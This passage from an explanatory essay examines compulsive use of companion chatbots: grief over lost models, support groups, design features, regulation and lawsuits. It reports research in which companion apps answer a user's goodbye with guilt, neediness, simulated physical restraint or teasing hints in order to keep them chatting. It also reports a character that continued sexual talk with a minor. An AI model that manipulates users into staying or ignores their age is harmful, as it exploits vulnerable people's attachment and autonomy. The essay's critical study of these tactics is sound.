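Withdrawal and grief can look alike for a week or two, and getting back what was lost would relieve both. The relief that users felt when Replika and OpenAI reversed their decisions therefore doesn't show which of the two they had been experiencing.

Whether a substitute helps is a better guide to whether people are feeling craving or grief. Another brand of cigarettes will relieve a smoker's craving, but meeting an equally kind man does not relieve a widow's grief. Many GPT-4o users had access to GPT-5, could ask it to be warmer, and could choose among several rival chatbots, yet they still wanted GPT-4o. In 2024 Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported a similar reaction to an update to Replika. Users who felt that the update had ended their companion's identity tended to mourn it and to value the "new" companion less. Both cases look more like grief than craving.

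The evidence is not conclusive, because the substitutes may have given people too little approval. If GPT-5 approved of people less even when they asked for warmth, they may have missed the approval rather than a friend. A researcher could test this by offering people who have lost a companion a choice between the same character with cooler replies and a new character with replies as warm as before. People in withdrawal from approval should prefer the new character, while people in mourning should prefer the old one. The exception would be mourners who take the coolness as a sign that the old character is no longer the same, which is roughly what happened with Replika. Because a chatbot character consists of little besides its manner, researchers may never be able to separate the two explanations completely.

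Timing would also help distinguish withdrawal from grief, since withdrawal should fade steadily within weeks, while grief tends to return with reminders, such as an anniversary or a song. Forum posts cannot show this difference, because people post when they are upset and stop when they recover.

Distress during short absences is better evidence for withdrawal, because the person hasn't lost the chatbot. 404 Media's *Inside ‘AI Addiction’ Support Groups* describes Nathan, a teenager who felt sad during the school day when he couldn't talk to his Character.AI bots, although they would be there that evening. Another person wrote that they got "really anxious" without ChatGPT, but also that they used it when stressed, so the anxiety could be the original stress coming back.

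Nathan's relapse is harder to attribute to withdrawal, because any symptoms would have faded long before it. He deleted the app in November 2023, after a sleepover where he had wished he could slip away from his friends to talk to the bots, and downloaded it again the following autumn. Wanting, in Berridge and Robinson's sense, would explain his return better, and so would a few months of boredom.

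### Groups modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous

In late November 2026, WIRED reported that chatbot users were turning to Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous (ITAA), a fellowship that follows the twelve steps of Alcoholics Anonymous. ITAA holds about 100 online and 30 in-person meetings a week, in ten languages, according to K-News' *Некоторые пользователи чат-ботов начали обращаться к программе «12 шагов»* (2026). WIRED did not say how many chatbot users had turned to ITAA. The meetings also serve people who struggle with gaming, pornography or the news, so the number of meetings doesn't show how common chatbot problems are.

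One member of a support group, a Swedish woman, uses Claude throughout her eight-hour working day and then talks to ChatGPT for several more hours about her health, money and relationships. She began cancelling plans with friends, stopped going to the gym, and slept and ate badly. She sought medical help but couldn't get it because her problem is not a recognised disorder. *Accros à ChatGPT ou Claude, ils rejoignent des groupes de parole* (Golberg, 2026) likewise presents the meetings as offering help with sobriety that no health system really provides.

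According to *Recovering from AI Addiction*, a page by Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous (ITAA), members felt "distraction, anxiety, and irritability" when they were not connected to their AI applications. This is close to the textbook account of withdrawal. But the page also refers to members' "impulsive buying dependence", apparently left over from a page about shopping. The list of symptoms may also have been adapted from another page, in which case it is not independent evidence about chatbots.

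Michigan Public (2026) describes another peer-support group, on Discord, whose members had spent hours in rambling conversations with chatbots that continually affirmed them. One of them, James, had believed he was talking to a digital god and "got dopamine from every prompt". His account fits the idea that constant approval drives compulsive use. David, a web developer who helps run one of the Reddit groups, told 404 Media that he keeps regenerating replies until he hits the jackpot, as on a slot machine. Each man may be right about what kept him using chatbots.

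Members of ITAA do not have to give up technology altogether. They decide which uses are acceptable and abstain from the rest, so the Swedish woman could keep using Claude for work and stop using ChatGPT in the evenings. But she would still spend her workday using a chatbot, whereas an alcoholic can give up drinking entirely.

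## Design features that increase or reduce compulsive use

Members of ITAA choose which uses of chatbots to give up, but the company behind a chatbot decides how it responds when a user says goodbye, whether it sends notifications and whether it suggests breaks. Researchers have tested only a few of these features on chatbots. Most of their tests measured how long people stayed in a conversation, and a feature can lengthen a conversation without making the chatbot harder to quit.

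### Replies that resist a goodbye

People often tell a chatbot that they are leaving instead of just closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a farewell in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing companion app. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest.

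The researchers tested how six companion apps answer a farewell by having GPT-4o pose as a user 200 times on each. It chatted for four exchanges and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the answers. PolyBuzz used emotional pressure to keep the user there in 59% of its answers, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none. The average for the other five apps, without Flourish, was 37.4%. If people say goodbye on those five as often as they do on Cleverbot and Flourish, 4% to 9% of conversations would contain one of these replies.

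In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot companion called Jessie and were then told to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five lines from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from an imaginary app and rated how much they would want to stop using it.

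| Tactic | Line used | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent after the farewell | Average messages after the farewell | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | An ordinary goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neediness | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
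| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| A hint of something more | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, matches the increase in the number of messages people sent after the hint. Time spent chatting rose only about sixfold, by 82 seconds, and the messages averaged about five words. Some increase was almost inevitable, because people had to reply to find out what the "one more thing" was.

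Much of the extra conversation consisted of people trying to leave politely. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants wrote again after saying goodbye, and in three-quarters of them people repeated that they were going. About 43% were courteous about it, and one person whom the character had grabbed by the arm offered to come back after eight that evening. The participants had no particular reason to leave, since the researchers had told them when to say goodbye. People who do have a reason, such as needing sleep, might be harder to keep in the conversation.

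In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 but left expected enjoyment at about 57. People stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it more, which is consistent with wanting without liking. But unlike a craving, which returns the next day, curiosity about an unfinished sentence ends when the person gets the answer. The hint also worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on attachment.

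Anger also kept some people writing, mostly to object. Neediness and restraint made people much more inclined to quit the app, but the hint did not. Companies that watch their cancellation rates would therefore have a reason to drop those two clumsy tactics and keep the hint, which was the most effective.

The audit doesn't show that companies planned these replies. Users create many of the characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a character written as a possessive vampire may grab the user's arm because that fits the role. The experiments are strong evidence that such replies delay an exit by a minute or so, but they don't show whether the replies cause compulsive use, because nobody checked whether people came back more often or found it harder to cut down.

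### Guilt over deleting a companion

Character.AI users have shared screenshots of an account deletion notice warning that they would lose "the love that we shared" along with their chats. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes Replika users who felt guilt and shame at abandoning a companion, sometimes after the companion had said it was hurt or afraid. Such guilt could keep people using an app after they stop enjoying it.

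Guilt can also drive people away. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would become of his companion if he could no longer talk to her. The thought had struck him a day earlier, and he had not spoken to her since because he could not face her. In De Freitas and colleagues' main experiment, guilt did not explain why people stayed, but few would feel guilty about leaving a character they had met 15 minutes earlier. Knox and colleagues present their account as a set of hypotheses, which a company could test by showing some departing users a plain deletion screen and others an emotional one, then counting how many completed the deletion and how many had returned a month later.

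### Notifications, memory, voice and follow-up questions

Notifications prompt people to open an app when they weren't thinking about it. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, reports that users receive emails from new characters, which draw them into more conversations. No published trial appears to have tested switching such messages off. The closest evidence is a 2024 phone study by Cynthia Dekker and colleagues, in which people who disabled their notifications for a week did not clearly spend less time on their phones or check them less often. Habit seems to have been enough to keep them checking. Notifications may matter more for people who have just decided to stay away from an app, since an email from a favourite character could draw them back.

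Memory had mostly null effects in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. In theory, it should make a chatbot harder to leave, because the user would have to tell a new one about their divorce or their children's names again. But the trial's participants had only a few weeks of shared history to lose, so the result is weak evidence about someone who has confided in one companion for two years.

OpenAI expected voice to increase attachment, and its 2024 safety report on GPT-4o warned that audio could make people more likely to treat the model as human (quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)*, 2025). In the company's later four-week trial, however, people who used voice reported less dependence than people who typed for the same length of time. That comparison has the weaknesses described earlier, but it is a reason not to assume that speaking to a chatbot is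 more habit-forming than typing.

Follow-up questions make long conversations easier because the user doesn't have to think of something to write. As part of an argument about users' control, *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) observes that chatbots often end an answer by asking which of several things the user would like next. The paper has no data on the effect of these questions. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companion-like behaviour, has a category for replies that try to keep the user engaged after answering the question. Researchers can use it to compare how often different models do this, but not to find out whether it keeps users engaged.

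The hint that De Freitas and colleagues studied is the closest thing to a test of follow-up questions, and it suggests that an unfinished exchange can briefly keep people in a conversation. But many follow-up questions are useful. An offer to turn a recipe into a shopping list may save the user from writing another message, so removing all follow-up questions could lengthen some conversations.

### Break reminders and daily limits

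A break reminder adds a stopping cue that a chatbot conversation lacks. It could help someone who has lost track of time, but it is less obvious why it would help someone who knows it is late and keeps chatting anyway. No published trial appears to have tested break reminders on chatbot users.

Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths reported in 2015 that messages shown after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine rarely got people to stop playing. A plain message ended 0.67% of the sessions in which it appeared. A message that also said that few people play for so long and that the odds do not improve with time ended 1.39%. Chatbot users may be easier to interrupt, since they have no losses to win back.

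The evidence for limits is better when people choose them. In the *Digital addiction* experiment, people who could set daily limits on their own apps cut their use by 22 minutes a day. Delay discounting may explain why, since people can set a limit in the morning before their preference reverses, while a reminder at midnight comes after it has.

A short pause before an app opens can also help reduce compulsive use. In 2023 David Grüning and colleagues studied 280 people who had installed one sec, an app that makes users wait a few seconds and then asks whether they still want to open an app such as Instagram. They gave up on 36% of their attempts to open such apps. A wait of a few seconds barely changes the value of a reward, so the pause probably worked by turning an automatic action into a decision. The participants had all installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, so they are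 a poor guide to users in general but quite a good one to compulsive users who want help.

Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, argue that unlimited availability can easily foster dependence. They also report that restrictions frustrate people who want a more human conversation, and that users share ways around safety measures on Reddit. Someone who reaches a limit imposed by a company can switch to a rival chatbot in seconds, unless they are attached to one character.

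### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Legislators often combine a suggestion to take a break with a reminder that the chatbot is not a person, on the assumption that users are confused or forget. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who doubt this assumption. Many people deliberately choose to talk to a chatbot, so they learn nothing from the reminder. Being told again that their one sympathetic listener is not a person may deepen the distress of users who are already isolated.

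Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not oppose all reminders that a chatbot isn't human, but they want companies to word and time them carefully. Their paper is an argument rather than a trial, though it fits other evidence. The woman who got "dopamine hits" from ChatGPT's praise while rolling her eyes knew she was talking to a chatbot. In Wenger and colleagues' experiments, people knew which replies came from an AI and still found them more comforting than the human ones.

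Reminders have a clearer use for people who have lost track of what they are talking to, such as the software developer who thought her husband was writing her chatbot's replies. But it is doubtful that a reminder would have persuaded her, because a person can work a reminder into a delusion like anything else.

### Cooler replies, referrals and planned endings

Whether making a chatbot less warm reduces attachment depends on the size of the change. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so a company that makes a very warm model slightly less warm could make it more attractive. To reduce attachment, the company would have to go well below the moderate level, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 suggests that some users would object.

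There are also commercial obstacles to making chatbots less warm toward teenagers by default. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 with special safeguards, but most of them failed in tests by Common Sense Media, according to *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026). The chatbot still talked to teenagers like a friend. Common Sense Media recommends that under-18s not use it.

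A chatbot can also point users towards other people. *INTIMA* has a category for such replies, but a referral helps only if the user has somebody to turn to. Maurich Novelli and colleagues quote a person who felt, after a chatbot rejected a show of strong emotion, that they had lost their last chance to talk to anyone. Suggesting that a user ring the sister they mentioned yesterday is probably better than a stock line about seeking support. No trial described so far has measured whether either kind of reply leads users to contact someone.

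Knox and colleagues suggest giving the relationship an ending. They take the idea from Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s. A neglected Tamagotchi died, which upset children, but some that were well cared for grew up, found a partner and moved away. A companion chatbot could similarly finish a course of conversations and leave for a new job. This might spare users the guilt of deleting it. It might also cause the kind of grief that followed the loss of GPT-4o, so users should probably agree to the ending at the start.

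Dividing a role-play into chapters would be easier to try. If each chapter resolved its crisis and didn't preview the next, a teenager would be less likely to stay up to find out what happens.

### Character.AI's restrictions on under-18s

Character.AI has taken stronger measures than any of these. In late 2024 it introduced a notification for users who had been on the app for an hour. In October 2025 it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat with characters, its main attraction. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit over several weeks until the full restriction began on 25 November. Under-18s could still use other features, including Stories, in which they steer a plot by making choices.

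Earlier that October, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed AB 1064, which would have required roughly what the company imposed on itself. The bill would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), Newsom feared the bill might lead to a total ban on minors' use, when adolescents need to learn to use AI safely.

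Nobody appears to have published figures on where the teenagers went. Some may have stopped, while others may have moved to other companion apps or ChatGPT, or lied about their age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes the age checks as weak and reports anecdotal evidence that young people still get in. This is based partly on the app's large following on TikTok, which is poor evidence because adults post there too. Without figures on where teenagers went, a fall in their use of Character.AI would not show that compulsive use had fallen.

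Some users in Namvarpour and colleagues' study supported sensible limits and a block on sexual content, but felt that a broad restriction took away something that helped them cope. They wanted alternatives and time to adjust. The gradual reduction gave them a few weeks, and Stories offered a substitute for role-play, but hardly for a chatbot they confided in.

Ambrose (2026) makes a broader objection to bans in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and argues that many copy measures that did not work for social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank generally sympathetic to the industry, published the report. Evidence that parental controls reduce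 compulsive use would strengthen the objection, but it is also missing.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) notes that several families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. The restriction may have driven away customers, but the company's finances were poor long before it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media found in the chief executive's declaration. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million.

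Long conversations added to those costs without raising what subscribers paid. But Character.AI also introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and both reward a company for keeping people on the app.

*An Update on Character.ai* (2026) says the company will close the platform if no suitable buyer comes forward. One bidder has offered $10 million for the app and the records of users' conversations, according to Brinsa in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. A closure would take a companion away from every remaining user at once. Researchers could learn more about withdrawal and substitution than they have from any paid experiment by surveying those users before the closure and every few days for two months afterward.

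### Reminder laws in California, New York and China

Two US state laws and a set of Chinese draft measures rely on timed reminders. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which could include some general assistants. It excludes chatbots that companies use only for customer service or productivity. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and the Cyberspace Administration of China published its draft measures on human-like AI in December 2025.

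| Rule | Who gets the reminder | When | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours of continuing use | Take a break; the chatbot is not human |
| New York, companion law | All users | At the start, then at least every three hours of continuing use | The chatbot is not human |
| China, draft measures | All users | After two hours of continuous use | Pause |

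New York's reminder does not suggest a break. Adults in California get no timed reminder, only a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. California's protection for minors also depends on whether the operator knows that the user is a minor. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study told a character that they were underage, and the character continued to use sexual language. Courts may have to decide whether an operator knows a user is underage when the user has told only the chatbot.

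None of the intervals seems to be based on evidence. The Senate committee's analysis of SB 243 presents the three-hour reminder as a response to users' attachment and to harmful incidents, but gives no reason for choosing three hours. In the MIT Media Lab's survey, more than 90% of regular companion users reported sessions of under an hour. If 10% of sessions lasted longer than an hour and the chance of stopping stayed the same each hour, 1% would reach two hours and 0.1% would reach three. Real sessions probably vary more, with a few very long ones, but most users would still never see a reminder.

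That might be acceptable if the reminders reached the people in trouble. The man with five virtual lovers spent about two hours a day with them, too little to trigger either state's repeat reminder. If the sessions were continuous, the teenager who reported 89 hours in a week would have seen several reminders a day. But SB 243 does not define a continuing interaction, so an operator might restart the timer whenever a user takes a short break.

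Earlier versions of SB 243 were broader. As introduced to the Senate committee, the bill required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", which is close to a definition of a variable-ratio schedule. Its reminders also applied to all users. The California Assembly's *SB 243*, a committee analysis, shows that the ban on unpredictable rewards was still in the bill after the Senate passed it. The final law contains neither that ban nor the one on encouraging more use.

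The ban on unpredictable rewards would have been hard to obey, because any chatbot that writes fresh replies produces some better than others. Dropping the rule on encouraging use was the greater loss, since it might have covered replies that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. China's draft addresses such replies directly by requiring companion services to offer an easy way to exit, forbidding them to obstruct users who want to leave, and requiring them to stop promptly when a user asks to exit by a button or keyword. It also forbids providers to make dependence a design goal. Of the rules on timing and exit, the one on goodbyes has the best experimental support.

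The reports required by California's chatbot law will provide little information about compulsive use. From July 2027, operators must report how often they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. They don't have to report how long people talk, how many break reminders they issue, or how many people stop chatting after a reminder.

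### Addictive design in court

American courts have mostly considered addictive design in cases about social media. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees a large group of federal lawsuits against the platforms by young users and schools. In November 2023 she let claims proceed over accounts that are hard to delete and the lack of tools for users to limit their own time. She blocked claims over endless feeds and the absence of default time limits because Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for publishing what other people post.

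That legal protection fits chatbots less well because they write their own replies. Companies have instead argued that the replies are protected speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, had brought the case. Conway also allowed claims that the app was a defective product, but only where they concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the harm.

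That March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. In August, Meta agreed to sweeping changes to protect children on Instagram and Facebook, according to *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026).

These outcomes change companies' incentives, but they are poor evidence about causes. Jurors decide whether a product probably contributed to one person's injuries, and they hear about all its features together. They cannot see how that person would have fared without notifications. The bankruptcy may also delay answers about Character.AI, because a Chapter 11 filing normally halts lawsuits against the company.

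### Matching features to theories

If approval drives compulsive use, designers need to change the chatbot's replies so that it still gives practical help but stops endorsing whatever the user has done. Time limits would leave the attraction intact. The farewell experiments give little support to the idea that approval drives compulsive use. "I exist solely for you, remember?" is the most flattering of the five lines, yet people left sooner after it than after any of the others, and it made them want to quit. However, they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and they might find it harder to leave a devoted companion they had known for two years.

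If unpredictable rewards cause compulsive use, the remedy is to end the retry loop by removing the regenerate button and making the quality of replies more even. But this could simply make a better product that people keep using. When Chai's filter removed poor replies, users regenerated less, but more of them were still active a month later. The hint of "one more thing" fits this account best because it suggests a reward of unknown value, and users would lose almost nothing if such lines were banned.

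If instant availability causes compulsive use, designers should add a delay of fixed length, so that the timing of replies stays predictable. A long delay would make a chatbot useless to someone who needs help urgently, such as with a burst pipe, so it could begin only after a bedtime or daily limit that the user has set. The reminders in the three sets of rules add almost no delay, because the user can dismiss them and carry on.

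If the sceptics are right, compulsive use is a symptom of loneliness, and none of these design changes treats the cause. A lonely person would still be lonely with a slower, less warm chatbot, and may do better with a referral that leads to actual company.

A company could compare the remedies among adults who have asked for help with cutting down. It would randomly assign each person to the usual chatbot, one that does not endorse their actions, one without a regenerate button, or one that waits ten minutes before each reply once they pass a limit they set themselves. The main outcome would be the share of people who still broke their limit in the eighth week. With about 1,600 people in each group, the company could detect a fall from 50% to 45%. It would also need to record use of rival chatbots, because a person who breaks the same limit on another app has not cut down.
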